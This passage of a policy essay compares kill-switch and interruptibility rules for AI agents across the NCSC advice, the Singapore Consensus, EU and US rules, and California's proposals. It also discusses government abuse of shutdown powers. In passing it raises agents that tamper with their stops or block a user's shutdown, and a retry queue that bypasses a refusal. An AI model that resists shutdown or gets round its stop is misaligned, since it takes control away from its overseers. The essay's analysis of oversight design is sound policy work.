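### Official advice and the Singapore Consensus

Guidance can be more specific than law because it isn't binding. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that in August 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations always to be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent's activity immediately. The advice is interim, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* says formal guidance will replace it.

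In earlier guidance, the NCSC told organisations to decide before deploying an agent who owns it, who monitors it and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines interruptibility as people's ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with. It recommends that developers put these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning and allow for responses short of a full shutdown, such as slowing the agent down or isolating it. Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs is responsible for undoing the agent's effects when necessary.

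This definition addresses bypass better than Article 14 does, but only partly. It protects the stop from tampering by the agent, but the shop's retry queue can still send a refused refund without any tampering. It also requires more than is possible, since nobody can reverse a sent e-mail. A more practical version would require the agent to wait before taking any action that people cannot undo.

Bengio and colleagues find similar ideas in a Chinese safety framework, which calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in highly autonomous systems, and in a Singaporean case study of OpenClaw, which recommends running the kill switch on a separate system that the agent cannot change. An OpenAI paper on governing agents also argues that an agent should not be able to block a user's attempt to shut it down. According to Perez, OpenAI's safety framework contains no such commitment for models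 in use, so the paper's principle may not govern the company's products.

### How the rules compare

| Instrument | A stop must exist | It takes priority | It resists bypass | Somebody tests it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation, with ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1 | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | Partly: all modes, related equipment, minimum reliability | Yes |
| ISO 14119 | Covers interlocks already chosen for a guard | Not its subject | Yes, including the motive to defeat it | Yes, at intervals for some devices |
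| EU algorithmic trading rules | Yes | Must cancel orders immediately | Partly: covers all venues, with a second stop at each venue | Yearly test of failure arrangements |
| US market access rule | A gate, not a kill switch | Blocks orders before entry | Yes, under the broker's exclusive control | Yearly review |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Yes, for high-risk systems | Not stated | Only in a recital | No specific test |
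| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Yes, for the largest companies | Not stated | Treats sabotage as an incident but sets no design rule | After an emergency order |
| California's recommendations | Yes, for large developers | State orders take effect at once | Calls for verified containment | Yes, by demonstration |
| Singapore Consensus (voluntary) | Yes | At any point | Yes, against the agent | Not in this principle |

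The AI texts cover who may order a stop in more detail than what the stop has to achieve. Machine rules are written on the assumption that anyone near a press may hit the button, and most of their detail concerns what happens afterwards. Machine designers have an easier task because a press has one power supply and stays in one place. That makes the AI rules harder to write, but it doesn't explain why they leave out testing, which the shop could do with a one-cent refund.

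No rule in the table requires complete mediation for AI agents. The US market access rule, which applies to a different field, comes closest because it requires every order a broker sends to the market to go through the controls.

### Leaving the details to standards

There is a good case for keeping technical detail out of legislation. A legally required 35-second shutdown would be too slow for a trading system and dangerously fast for a chemical plant. Agent software also changes within months, while amending the EU AI Act takes far longer. Engineers can revise a standard without changing the law, and a provider can use a method other than the standard's if it shows that the result is as safe.

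The machinery rules follow this pattern, which is often cited in favour of short laws, but they leave less to the standards than Article 14 does. The Regulation itself requires the stop to work in every mode, stay engaged until somebody releases it, and act on related equipment. ISO 13850 adds details such as the reliability figure. Article 14 leaves both the method and most of the intended result to a standard.

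AI laws could follow the machinery rules and specify the result a stop must achieve. An approval stop would have to hold every effect it claims to control, cover parallel steps and helpers, stay in force until an authorised person lifts it, and pass a test before use and after major changes. Standards could then specify how to test an agent with 40 helpers. Complying would cost small firms money, so it would make sense to limit the duty to effects that are serious or hard to reverse.

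The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep a shutdown capability, but following the published standards on how to shut down would be voluntary unless the department put the same content into its binding rules.

### Abuse of shutdown powers

A government with the power to stop dangerous systems can also use it to stop harmless ones or punish a company it dislikes. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, three days after one of them was publicly released. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, and one model was available worldwide again on 1 July.

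Perez reports that the government pointed to a way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and already known, that other public models could do comparable things and that nobody had shown any harm. The company had an obvious interest in saying so. But the government never published the export-control order it used, so outsiders could not judge whether the shutdown was justified. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

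The AI Kill Switch Act would require orders to be proportionate and the department to report to Congress on each one. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if the department didn't answer within five days. A federal appeals court could review the order, though the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

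The list of triggers is also broad and includes a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this could cover an agent that deletes its owner's e-mail, if the agent runs on a large enough model. Proportionality would then be the main protection against an excessive order.

Under California's recommendations, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control before issuing an emergency order, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report from Anadolu Agency. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed. The state could act before any harm occurred, whereas the federal bill requires an incident to have happened already. Acting earlier could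 save lives but makes mistakes more likely, because officials must judge what might happen. Under both plans, the order would take effect before a court reviewed it. An emergency power could hardly work if a court had to review each order first, so it matters more that the review happens quickly afterward.

A wrongful or clumsy shutdown also hurts people who had no part in the dispute. If the company behind the shop's model has to switch it off, the agent may leave a customer's exchange half finished. SB 1047 would have made developers consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and the AI Kill Switch Act directs the department to weigh the same risk when it writes its rules. A hospital may benefit from that, but a shop needs its own plan for a model that suddenly stops working, and its gate should keep holding unapproved refunds while the model is off.

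A central switch would also create a security risk, since anyone who stole access to it could shut down many services at once. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the federal bill would not give the department direct access to companies' servers. Each company would carry out the shutdown order itself. A single theft would then do less damage, and the company could shut down its systems in a safe sequence, but the government would have to rely on the company's own stop working.
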